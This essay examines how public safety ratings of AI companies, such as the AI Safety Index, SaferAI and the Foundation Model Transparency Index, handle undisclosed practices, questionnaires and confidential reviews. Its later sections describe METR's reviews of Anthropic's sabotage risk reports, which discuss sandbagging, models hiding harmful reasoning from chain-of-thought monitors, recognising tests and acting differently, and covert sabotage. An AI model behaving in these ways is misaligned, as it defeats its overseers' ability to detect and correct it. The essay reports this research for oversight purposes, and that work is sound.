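# Using non-public information in public safety ratings of AI companies

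## What do public safety ratings of AI companies measure, and what can they not see?

A public safety rating of an AI company is a score or grade of its safety practices, published by an outside rater such as a non-profit, a group of university researchers or a single person with a website. Readers can use these ratings to compare companies. Raters ask, for instance, whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, whether it has a written plan for a model that fails such a test, and whether employees can raise concerns without retaliation. Nearly all their evidence is public: the companies' own documents, benchmark scores and news reports.

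A public safety rating is one kind of third-party assessment, which is any examination of a company or its models by an outside body, whether or not it produces a grade. If a company hires a laboratory to test a model before launch and report the results in a private memo, that is also a third-party assessment. An audit is a stricter kind, in which the outsider uses non-public information to check the company's claims or practices against a stated standard. Non-public information means facts about the company's models, practices or decisions that it has not published. These facts count as confidential evidence if the outsider agrees not to publish them without permission.

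Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a "Safety Index" that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The name can mislead, because the index tests models rather than the companies that build them. A company could do well on it without having a security team or keeping a record of its own accidents.

A rater who wanted to judge a company thoroughly would want several kinds of non-public information:

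- unreleased models, including those that the company's own staff already use
- internal test results, which may be fuller than the summary in a system card (the document that a company publishes alongside a new model)
- security measures, above all those that protect the model weights, the learned numbers with which a thief could run the model
- monitoring of internal use, meaning the checks on what staff and AI agents do with models inside the company
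- incident records, including near misses that never reached the press
- minutes of safety decisions, which would show who approved a release, on what evidence, and who objected

### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a good rating to examine because it is broad and documents its method in detail. The Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. It published the Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, in July, and its home page listed no newer one in early December 2026. The previous edition came out in December 2025, so the next may come soon.

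The Institute first chooses indicators, the separate items on which companies are scored. Of the 37 indicators, 35 come from the previous edition, and the two new ones cover a company's response to major safety incidents and the military use of its systems. The Institute then selected companies based on how capable their models were on Arena, a public leaderboard, on 11 April 2026 and whether they were still investing in new systems, while making sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. It chose nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the United States; Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China; and Mistral from Europe.

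Next, the staff gather evidence. For this edition, they stopped on 3 June 2026. They read system cards, research papers, policy documents, blog posts, and interviews and testimony by company leaders, along with benchmark results, press investigations and other groups' research. They also send the companies a questionnaire, which five of the nine answered. They compile all of this into grading sheets that list the findings on each company for each indicator.

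Seven outside experts then grade the companies. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each reviewer grades the domains that fit their expertise and gives every company one letter grade per domain. Reviewers do not score individual indicators, and the indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so a reviewer can give one indicator far more weight than the rest. The grading scale uses absolute standards, so all nine companies could fail.

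| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers look at | Highest and lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws | C+ to F |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, incidents, military use | B- to F |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published plans for identifying and controlling severe risks | B- to F |
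| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy and research for controlling much more capable systems | D+ to F |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers | B to F |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published specifications, voluntary pledges, incident reporting, lobbying | B+ to D- |

Each letter grade counts as a number on the American grade-point scale (4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, 3.3 for a B+, down to 0 for an F). A domain score is the mean of the reviewers' grades in that domain, and the overall score is the mean of the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI had 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Mistral came last with 0.33.

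Each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score however many indicators it has, which readers would not guess from the final letter grade. If a reviewer weights the indicators within a domain equally, each of the four on governance counts for 1/24 of the overall score and each of the ten on information sharing for only 1/60. The Institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so nobody outside can tell whether a C reflects general agreement or a split between a B and a D.

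The letters also exaggerate small changes. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.28 half a year later. The boundary for a C+ is 2.3, so a drop of 0.03 lowered its grade from C+ to C. (The Index's table and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) both list the C, though a line in the Index's results text still lists a C+.) xAI's score fell much further, from 1.17 to 0.65, but some of that change could come from the two new indicators or the one new reviewer on the panel.

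The Index mostly measures documented practice, but it also includes direct tests of models and indicators of a company's stance. The benchmarks in the Current Harms domain test released models directly, so a company cannot improve those results by describing itself well. Some indicators under Information Sharing record a company's stance. Companies get credit under one for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, and under another for filling in the Institute's own questionnaire.

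### Three narrower methods

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, reads far fewer documents, but much more closely. It assesses frontier safety frameworks, the policies companies publish on how they will identify, measure and contain catastrophic risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard, with five possible scores in between. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "may consider". The team published each score with the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

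The scores were low. Anthropic led with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they calculate that a company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51%. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. They also assessed an Anthropic framework that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI has continued its ratings since that assessment and last updated them in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators in its own Safety Frameworks domain, but its own reviewers assign the grades.

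Another method is to rate companies against their own commitments. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as adversarial testing, the security of model weights and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) divides these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. It scores companies only on material they had released by the end of 2024, and excludes leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two members of the research team independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%; the whole team settled the rest by discussion. OpenAI scored 83.3%, Apple 13.3%, and the mean was 53.3%.

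Yes-or-no scoring is easier to check than a letter grade, but it can give odd results. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks for watermarking and provenance, many of them because they make no audio or image models to watermark. Eleven scored zero on the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in the body of the paper. Only the lower figure is possible, because eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%.

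AI Lab Watch is a scorecard by one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who last updated it in September 2025. When he announced its rebuilt version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. A reader asked why it then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing or any existing substitute, and that more cautious formats would leave out real information. Someone who had worked on the site's design added that the numbers help people find where companies differ. Another reader called the percentages guesswork, wanted them removed, and asked what a score of 37% was supposed to mean, which is a fair question about most of these ratings.

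The choice of documents can affect a rating as much as the companies' conduct does. On AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%, but on SaferAI's criteria Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, so both rankings can be accurate about what they measured. Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on how it will model risks and monitor models after release, while other ratings also count research output and system cards, where Google DeepMind is stronger.

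### Missing, or only unpublished?

All these methods give the same score to a company that lacks a practice and one that has it but has never disclosed it. A rater who finds no evidence of a programme to detect employees who might steal model weights, for example, cannot tell whether the company has no such programme or has a good one it has never mentioned. Wang and colleagues give a zero when their search does not find sufficient documentation, and SaferAI gives 0% when a framework does not mention the point. The four companies that failed Risk Assessment in the AI Safety Index were among those that the Institute said offered "little to no substance to assess".

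How much a blank should count against a company depends on how freely companies with the practice tend to publish it. Suppose that a share *p* of companies have some practice, that a company which has it publishes evidence with probability *d*, and that nobody makes false claims. The probability that a silent company has the practice after all is then

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

As an illustration, suppose half of companies have the practice (*p* = 0.5). If nine in ten of those companies publish it, a company that publishes nothing about the practice has about a 9% chance of having it, so a low mark is usually deserved. If only two in ten publish it, the chance is 44%, so a low mark is wrong almost half the time.

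Public documents do not give separate estimates of *p* and *d*, only their product, the share of companies that have the practice and have also published it. In the White House study, all sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, as one would expect when disclosure also helps to sell the models. Only Anthropic indicated that it had an insider risk programme. A researcher would find the same one in sixteen whether a single company had such a programme and disclosed it, or all sixteen had one and fifteen kept quiet. Reading further in the same documents would not settle which is closer to the truth.

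The Future of Life Institute concedes most of this in its section on limitations. It writes that because companies control what they disclose, it is hard to distinguish "between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". It therefore built the indicators around what outsiders can see. Its example is spending on cybersecurity to protect model weights. Companies rarely disclose this, so the Index looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their frontier systems. That is reasonable to grade, but it doesn't show how well a company protects its weights. A company could test carefully whether its model can break into other people's computers and still leave its own computers poorly guarded. The Institute adds that its indicators cover only some of the practices that matter, and that its focus on what it can document may undervalue things like safety culture.

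Even expert reviewers using the same grading sheet disagree about how to interpret missing public information. On governance, some members of the Index's panel found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies. All three got an F. Chinese rules require filings and security assessments before deployment, and the Future of Life Institute told its reviewers that the scarcity of voluntary commitments from Chinese firms may partly reflect different regulatory expectations and channels for engaging with policy. If so, a lack of public disclosure by these firms is weaker evidence of inaction than it would be in a country where companies mainly regulate themselves.

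Public ratings can also be too high. The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. SaferAI's method has the same gap, because it checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works or anyone follows it. Stelling and colleagues mention xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A rating based on the framework alone would have given xAI credit for that commitment. Public ratings may therefore overrate careless companies that write well, just as they may underrate careful ones that write little. Without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell which has happened in a given case.

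When the rater Guidelight published grades of AI companies in August 2026, companies replied that the grades missed practices they follow internally.

### The case for marking silence down

A serious reply to that complaint is that publication is itself a safety practice. A safety framework is supposed to let people outside the company see in advance what it will do when a model turns out to be dangerous, and an unpublished framework cannot do that, however good its contents. Stelling and colleagues based their criteria on practices they believe companies should document publicly. They accept that detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but argue that this exposure is part of the accountability that frameworks exist to provide.

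Publication also lets outsiders notice when a company changes its commitments. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach a danger threshold. Critics could compare the old wording with the new because both were public. A company could have dropped a private pledge without outsiders knowing. Other companies can also copy a published practice, and it is harder for them to argue that it is impractical.

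Wang and colleagues face a harder version of the objection, because only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, promised publication. They accept that a company may have kept the other seven without saying so. They still score disclosure because the companies made their promises in public and have spoken in favour of transparency. They also think it is fairer, since each company decides what to release and so controls its own score.

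This seems right for many indicators. It is hard to think of a good reason to hide a whistleblowing policy, and a company that does so has arguably earned a poor mark. But the argument supports a low mark only for openness, and a rating like the AI Safety Index already has a domain for that. When withholding information also lowers the marks for risk assessment and governance, readers can't tell how much of an F reflects the company's conduct and how much reflects its failure to disclose.

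The argument is weakest for the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that full openness about how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them. They still think most companies could disclose more, since at least one company met each of the indicators on this commitment. Most companies could probably say whether they have an insider threat programme. But publishing enough detail to show whether the programme would catch anyone would also help insiders evade it.

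## What have company questionnaires added to public ratings?

The simplest way for a rater to learn what a company has not published is to ask, as the Future of Life Institute does for its AI Safety Index. It emailed a survey to companies on 20 April 2026 and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the companies had about six weeks to reply. Most questions are multiple choice, with some space for explanations and links. Companies can skip any question, and several employees can work on the same form.

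The Institute tells companies not to include anything confidential, because it prints every response in full in an appendix after grading. An answer may start out as non-public information, but it is public by the time anyone reads the grade. Reviewers see the answers only a few weeks before everyone else does, so the survey gives them no confidential evidence in the sense used here.

This limits what the Institute can usefully ask. It has no questions about how companies protect their model weights, and a detailed public answer on that subject would also help thieves. OpenAI used the form's free text box to describe its security work, but mostly listed programmes that outsiders can already join, such as its bug bounty.

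### What the Institute asks

The survey covers four subjects:

- whistleblowing (16 questions), including who oversees reports, which concerns and people the policy covers, and whether employment agreements could deter someone from speaking out
- external testing before release (7 questions), including who tested the model, how independent they were, how much access they had and for how long, and whether they could publish their findings
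- internal deployment (3 questions), meaning what tests and safeguards a company requires before its own staff use a new model widely
- safety practices, frameworks and teams (9 questions), including emergency plans, the size of safety teams, and whether the company released the same version of the model that it had tested

The survey questions add up to 35, the number in the Future of Life Institute's description of its method. But the survey's introduction gives 34, and the counts in the appendix headings also add up to 34. The discrepancy is in the part on external testing, where the heading gives the number of questions as six, but there are seven. The extra one is probably the question about each tester's independence, since the Institute writes that it changed its treatment of external evaluations for this edition. The corresponding heading in the Winter 2025 edition also gave six.

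The Institute asks about each company's most capable public model, but its form still lists older ones, such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI answered about GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind about Gemini 3.1 Pro, so both seem to have understood what the Institute wanted. A company that followed the list, however, would have described tests of a model it had since replaced.

### A "no" that public documents could not supply

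The clearest gain from the Future of Life Institute's survey is an answer that reflects poorly on OpenAI. The Institute asks whether companies have a written policy of notifying outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds their own threshold for unacceptable risk, even if they never release the model. OpenAI chose "No policy". The Institute copied this answer into its grading sheet on incident reporting, and it recommends that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

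Public documents did not show whether OpenAI lacked such a policy or kept it private. The company's answer to one multiple-choice question settled this, assuming its staff answered accurately, and there is little reason to doubt such an admission. Google DeepMind answered the same question by quoting a paragraph from its published safety framework, so the reviewers learned nothing new.

OpenAI was similarly frank about internal deployment. The Institute asked whether outside testers had finished their work before or after many teams inside the company began to use the model. OpenAI had already explained publicly how it monitors its internal coding agents and had described the external tests in the GPT-5.5 system card. In the survey, it added that the tests finished after broad internal use had begun.

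In its findings on risk assessment, the Institute cites this answer as evidence that companies leave the period of internal use largely unassessed, and it advises OpenAI to evaluate these risks before broad internal use. It also describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose how its external tests relate to internal deployment. That seems to be a mistake, because another company also says in the appendix that its external tests came before internal deployment.

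The visible downside of this honesty for OpenAI was a specific public criticism, which companies that said less about internal deployment avoided. OpenAI's grade for risk assessment also fell from a B to a C+ between the two editions, but so did Anthropic's, and the Institute still ranks OpenAI first in the domain.

The question on testers' independence had a similar effect. OpenAI wrote that it had no financial ties to the government testing bodies of the United States and Britain or to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its list omitted Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, which also tested GPT-5.5, implying that OpenAI does have financial ties to them. Google DeepMind wrote that it pays its testers for their time and that the payments never depend on their conclusions. The Institute's findings cite both companies as examples of external testing in which payment constrains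 the testers' independence. Anthropic named the UK's AI Security Institute as a tester, but the grading sheet lists financial and governance ties only as "not specified".

I don't think the criticism of OpenAI and Google DeepMind is unfair, since payment is relevant to independence. But companies that leave the question blank face only a general complaint about limited disclosure, which is easier to tolerate.

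### Descriptions of documents that nobody outside can read

Whistleblowing policies are a harder case, because companies use the survey to describe documents they keep private. The Future of Life Institute's staff score these policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items, and give no points where they have no information. Google has a public code of conduct that tells employees where to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, but no public whistleblowing policy. It still scored 5.6 on average, and the Institute lists the company survey as its only source for that score. Anthropic scored 5.7 and OpenAI 5.4, both for policies that anyone can download.

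Google did not fill in this part of the survey in 2026. It chose an option meaning that nothing had changed since the previous year, so the details must come from earlier answers. In its Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute praised Google DeepMind for sharing those details.

The scores may well be right, but nobody outside Google can check its 5.6 item by item against the policy, as a reader can with OpenAI's 5.4. Google's secrecy can still lower its score on the Institute's separate indicator for how openly a company publishes its policy.

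Meta's public code of conduct mentioned a whistleblower policy without linking to it. In the survey, Meta confirmed that staff have access to the policy and wrote that it was developing a further procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI safety framework. Reports would go to an internal governance body, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The Institute gave Meta 4.7 for the quality of its policy, but the reviewers marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent, which an accurate description of its rules in a questionnaire need not reveal.

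Z.ai, which has published no safety framework, shows how differently reviewers can treat claims they cannot check. It ticked all five emergency-response measures on the form, including a rollback of a deployed model within 12 hours, a live drill in the past year and a named incident commander. The Institute then listed "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" among Z.ai's highlights, probably because of these answers. Z.ai also said that it has an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence under control, but has not published it because the field is changing quickly and much remains uncertain. It still received an F for existential safety. The reviewers were right to give little weight to a plan they had not read, and they had the same reason to give little weight to the emergency drill, which they had not seen.

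### Who answers, and does it raise the grade?

OpenAI and xAI answered the survey for the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 edition, which praised OpenAI for engaging with it comprehensively. Anthropic and Google DeepMind apparently did not, because the Winter 2025 edition credited both with becoming more transparent by completing it. Five of eight companies answered the Winter 2025 survey, and five of nine answered in Summer 2026, when Meta took part after declining in the winter and xAI stopped answering.

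| Company | Answered, Winter 2025 | Answered, Summer 2026 | Score, Winter 2025 | Score, Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.67 | 2.66 | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.31 | 2.28 | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 2.08 | 2.01 | -0.07 |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | 1.12 | 0.88 | -0.24 |
| Meta | No | Yes | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| xAI | Yes | No | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 |
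| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.98 | 0.87 | -0.11 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 1.02 | 0.47 | -0.55 |
| Mistral | Not rated | No | Not rated | 0.33 | n/a |

At first sight, answering the survey seems to raise a company's score. The only company that started answering is also the only one whose score rose, and the one that stopped had the second-largest fall. Companies also have a direct reason to answer, because submitting the survey is one of the ten indicators on information sharing.

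That indicator counts for too little to explain these changes, though. With equal weights, going from no credit to the equivalent of an A on it would add 4.0/60, or about 0.07, to the overall score, and Meta gained three times that. Reviewers can give the indicator more weight, but it would have to dominate the domain to account for the fall in xAI's score.

The answers themselves could have a larger effect, since they also serve as evidence for other indicators, but the size of that effect can't be determined from the table. Between the two editions, Meta also published a more detailed safety framework and ran more internal and external tests, and the reviewers noticed both changes. xAI's grade for information sharing fell from a C to a D after it stopped answering. But Z.ai's fell from a C- to a D although it answered both times, and DeepSeek's fell from a C- to a D- although it didn't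 answer either time. The indicators and the panel also changed between editions.

Between the Summer and Winter 2025 editions, by contrast, companies that began to answer the survey did not consistently gain more. Google DeepMind began to answer and gained 0.32, while Anthropic began to answer and gained only 0.03. DeepSeek gained 0.65 without answering the winter survey. Anthropic's governance grade fell from an A- to a B-, although it was praised in the same edition for sharing more about its whistleblowing policy.

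Selection is also a problem, because companies with good practices have more to gain from describing them. Those that answer would probably score higher even if no reviewer read the survey. The Institute could measure the survey's effect much better by asking its reviewers to grade each company from public evidence first, and again after reading the answers. The difference between the two grades would show what the survey had changed, because the company, reviewers and indicators would be the same for both.

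The current system rewards companies more reliably for submitting the form than for completing it. The Institute records a response as submitted even if the company skipped whole sections, as Z.ai and Google did with whistleblowing. On the quality of whistleblowing policies, a blank earns zero points, so a company loses nothing by skipping a question whose honest answer is "no". It therefore makes sense for a company that cares only about its grade to submit the form but answer only the questions that make it look good.

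xAI's case adds a small oddity. Because it did not answer in 2026, the Institute scored its whistleblowing policy from the answers it had given in the winter, and it received 1.0 out of 10. Reusing old answers seems better than throwing them away, but it also means that a company can stop answering and keep some of the credit.

### When disclosure is what the rater measures

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index uses company reports to score developers on how much they disclose. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators cover how developers build their main model, what it can do and how people use it. A developer earns a point for the disclosure itself, whereas reviewers for the AI Safety Index must judge what any new information from a company shows about its safety practices.

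For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, the Stanford researchers searched for public information themselves and gave companies a chance to contest the results. For the second edition, they asked developers to submit reports on the 100 indicators, and these reports could include information that had not been public (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, 2024). Fourteen developers submitted reports, which the team published after scoring them and discussing the scores with the companies.

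When asked, developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and the mean score rose from 37 to 58 between the two editions. The new disclosures could account for most of that 21-point rise, although the editions did not cover the same companies. Developers still said little about the copyright status of their training data, the people who label it, or the effects of their models on users.

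The mean score fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. Wan, Klyman and colleagues, in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), see this as a decline in transparency, but they had also changed the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. When a company submitted no report, they compiled one from public information. The 2024 average covered only companies that had agreed to take part, so including companies that hadn't agreed probably explains some of the fall.

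The Stanford index is better evidence than the AI Safety Index that a questionnaire can get companies to publish more. A company earns a specific point for each requested fact it provides. The points don't measure whether the disclosed practices are good, because a company can earn a point by clearly describing a weak practice.

### Errors that no one caught

The Future of Life Institute does not verify the survey answers, and its appendix contains signs that nobody checked them closely. One question is whether a company released the same version of its flagship model that went through the final safety evaluations. OpenAI's printed answer is that there were minor changes, which the model card for "3.1 Pro" did not mention. 3.1 Pro is a Google model, and the text is identical to Google DeepMind's answer in the same row. Presumably someone copied Google DeepMind's answer into OpenAI's cell,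 so readers of the appendix cannot tell what OpenAI answered.

Google DeepMind's answer is also somewhat inconsistent. It chose the option for having described all further changes in the model documentation, then explained that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention them. It justified this by saying that it describes such changes in its fuller safety reports and counts Gemini 3 Pro as its last new flagship model for this purpose. That may be a defensible reading of its framework, but a reviewer who looked only at the chosen option would have formed a better impression than one who read the explanation.

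The reviewers may also have seen conflicting versions of the same fact. Google DeepMind claimed in the survey to have fully implemented its safety framework, but the grading sheet lists that framework as still being implemented. The Institute gave its reviewers both documents, and the published findings don't resolve the conflict. Anthropic and Meta both claimed to have implemented most of their frameworks. The form asked them to name the missing parts, but neither company did so in its printed answer.

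A rater could fix some of these problems without special access by sending each company a proof of its answers to check, asking follow-up questions about contradictions, and marking in the grading sheet which claims rest on a company's word alone. These steps would catch copying errors and vague answers, but they would not show whether Z.ai ran its drill or whether Google's whistleblowing policy contains the protections Google described. Someone outside the company would have to see the records and the policy to confirm those claims, and a company could not keep such documents private if it submitted them through a survey whose answers the Institute prints in full.

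## What happened when companies gave outside assessors confidential access?

AI companies show unpublished documents and unreleased models to outsiders, mostly to people who test the models or review a company's safety arguments. In a typical test before release, an outside group signs a non-disclosure agreement, which limits what it may reveal, and then works with the unreleased model for a few weeks.

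### Testing unreleased models

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes what the company gives outside testers and the agreements they sign. For GPT-5, testers received early versions of the model and some of OpenAI's own test results. Groups working on biological and cyber risks also got versions with fewer safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Several others could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This helped them look for sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test.

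Some outside assessors reviewed OpenAI's methods instead of running their own tests. For the launch of its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the most harm a malicious user could do. Few outside groups have the equipment or expertise to repeat this work, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing reviewers its methods and results. They recommended changes, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

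OpenAI approves everything that its assessors publish about this work, which it says is to protect confidential information and check facts. According to contract excerpts that OpenAI published, testers can use their results in non-commercial research only if OpenAI approves the text in writing. The results, the contract terms, and the output of any model still unreleased on the planned publication date all count as confidential information. Since the definition of a model includes "versions and snapshots", a finding about an early version could stay confidential long after the finished model comes out. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

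Another clause in the excerpts would cause a rater more trouble, because it allows testers to use confidential information only to do their work for OpenAI. If a tester that also published ratings learned that OpenAI had skipped a planned safety check, it could not lower OpenAI's grade on that basis without permission, even if it kept the reason to itself.

METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have published reports after OpenAI reviewed them, so the company doesn't use its approval right to keep everything private. But outsiders can't tell whether it has ever refused approval, because a tester might not be free to say so.

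For the Winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collected other companies' terms, largely from their survey answers. Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish after a company review, which can lead to redactions. Z.ai said that its evaluators could publish without approval once a model was out. OpenAI also allows this for tests run on the released model, but evaluators then get little access that an ordinary customer lacks. At Google DeepMind, evaluators chose their own methods, but the company's staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. The longest continuous access for any evaluator was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five at Google DeepMind and more than five at xAI. The Institute listed no terms for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

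A rater would learn less from this kind of access than they might expect, because it covers a model and not the company. Someone who spends three weeks testing GPT-5 for dangerous abilities doesn't learn who approved its release, how OpenAI protects the weights or how many near misses the company has had.

### Reviewing a company's own safety argument

In 2025, Anthropic let METR see more of the reasoning behind its decisions. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's safety policy, and the company published it with METR's review.

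According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its staff worked on this from 20 August to late October and saw:

- the full report, including the passages that Anthropic planned to remove
- a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team
- unpublished samples from the company's alignment tests, which look for signs that a model has harmful goals
- the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold for autonomy
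- answers to follow-up questions, in writing and on calls

Anthropic also gave METR permission to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for reasoning about things like deception. A model trained that way might learn to leave such thoughts out of its chain of thought, and anyone monitoring it would see nothing wrong. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

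I think this is the clearest case of confidential access correcting what a company said about itself. Anthropic doesn't seem to have been hiding anything, since its own staff found the problem once METR pressed them. The Future of Life Institute might have received the same first answer in a survey and would have published it.

Even with confidential access, METR was limited in what it could check. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, which makes giving a false answer riskier. It also wanted to interview employees who had not read the answers, to see whether their accounts matched. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for newer models.

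METR compared the full report with the public version and judged the redactions small and reasonable. It confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one in the text. The only redactions that mattered to METR's own assessment were the estimates of computing power and some details on how Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differ. Readers still can't see this information, but they know that METR has seen it and thinks Anthropic was right to remove it.

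METR agreed that the risk was low and found Anthropic's reasoning mostly clear, but it identified three significant problems. METR thought Opus 4 might be able to reason about harmful goals without writing that reasoning down, and might recognise alignment tests and behave differently in them. Anthropic also hadn't explained how it judged the complexity of some kinds of sabotage. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor problems, but Anthropic fixed many of them, and the final version lists three significant and nine minor ones. Under their non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication but made no changes.

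### A veto, and harsher reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. METR writes that the two organizations were still piloting the process and that it wants to limit companies to redactions in future reviews. The veto was probably weaker than it sounds, because METR could tell people throughout that it was reviewing the report, and they could have guessed why if no review had appeared. In the end, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed since the previous model.

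METR read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public report, but they had little influence on its conclusions. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen questions influenced METR's conclusions more. For example, METR had been concerned that some training environments might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic had scanned the environments for this and shared more of the results, which reassured METR, although Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments.

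On another occasion, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at such sabotage than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors.

METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the information it shared only in these exchanges, so METR's judgement on the redactions covers only the five marked passages.

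Some of METR's criticism needed no special access. Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could do so within three months. METR pointed out that, according to the public system card, five of them had first said this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR thought they might have felt pressure to do so.

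Both reviews contain something close to grades, because METR rated the main claims in each report on the strength of the reasoning and on whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly enough. METR found significant problems with the reasoning for 3 of 16 claims in 2025 and 7 of 15 in 2026. In 2026, it was also uncertain whether to believe one of Anthropic's four key claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the company's tests. Anthropic's reasoning may have got worse, but it is also harder to argue that a more capable model is safe, and METR may have become stricter.

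METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about Opus 4.6, but it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

The 2026 ratings are for a version of the report that Anthropic revised in response to METR's criticism, which allowed METR to drop two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) recommends that people read its review of the original version instead. A rater would also have to choose which version to grade. Grading the original would show how well a company reasons without outside help, while grading the revision would reward the company for responding to criticism.

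In May 2026, METR was more critical of another Anthropic report's section on the risk from AI automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that this risk was very low. Anthropic had cited an internal survey on model use, which METR considered too small and coarse to be much evidence. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. A single grade for this section could not have shown both that the argument was weak and that the risk was low.

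### The pilot with four companies

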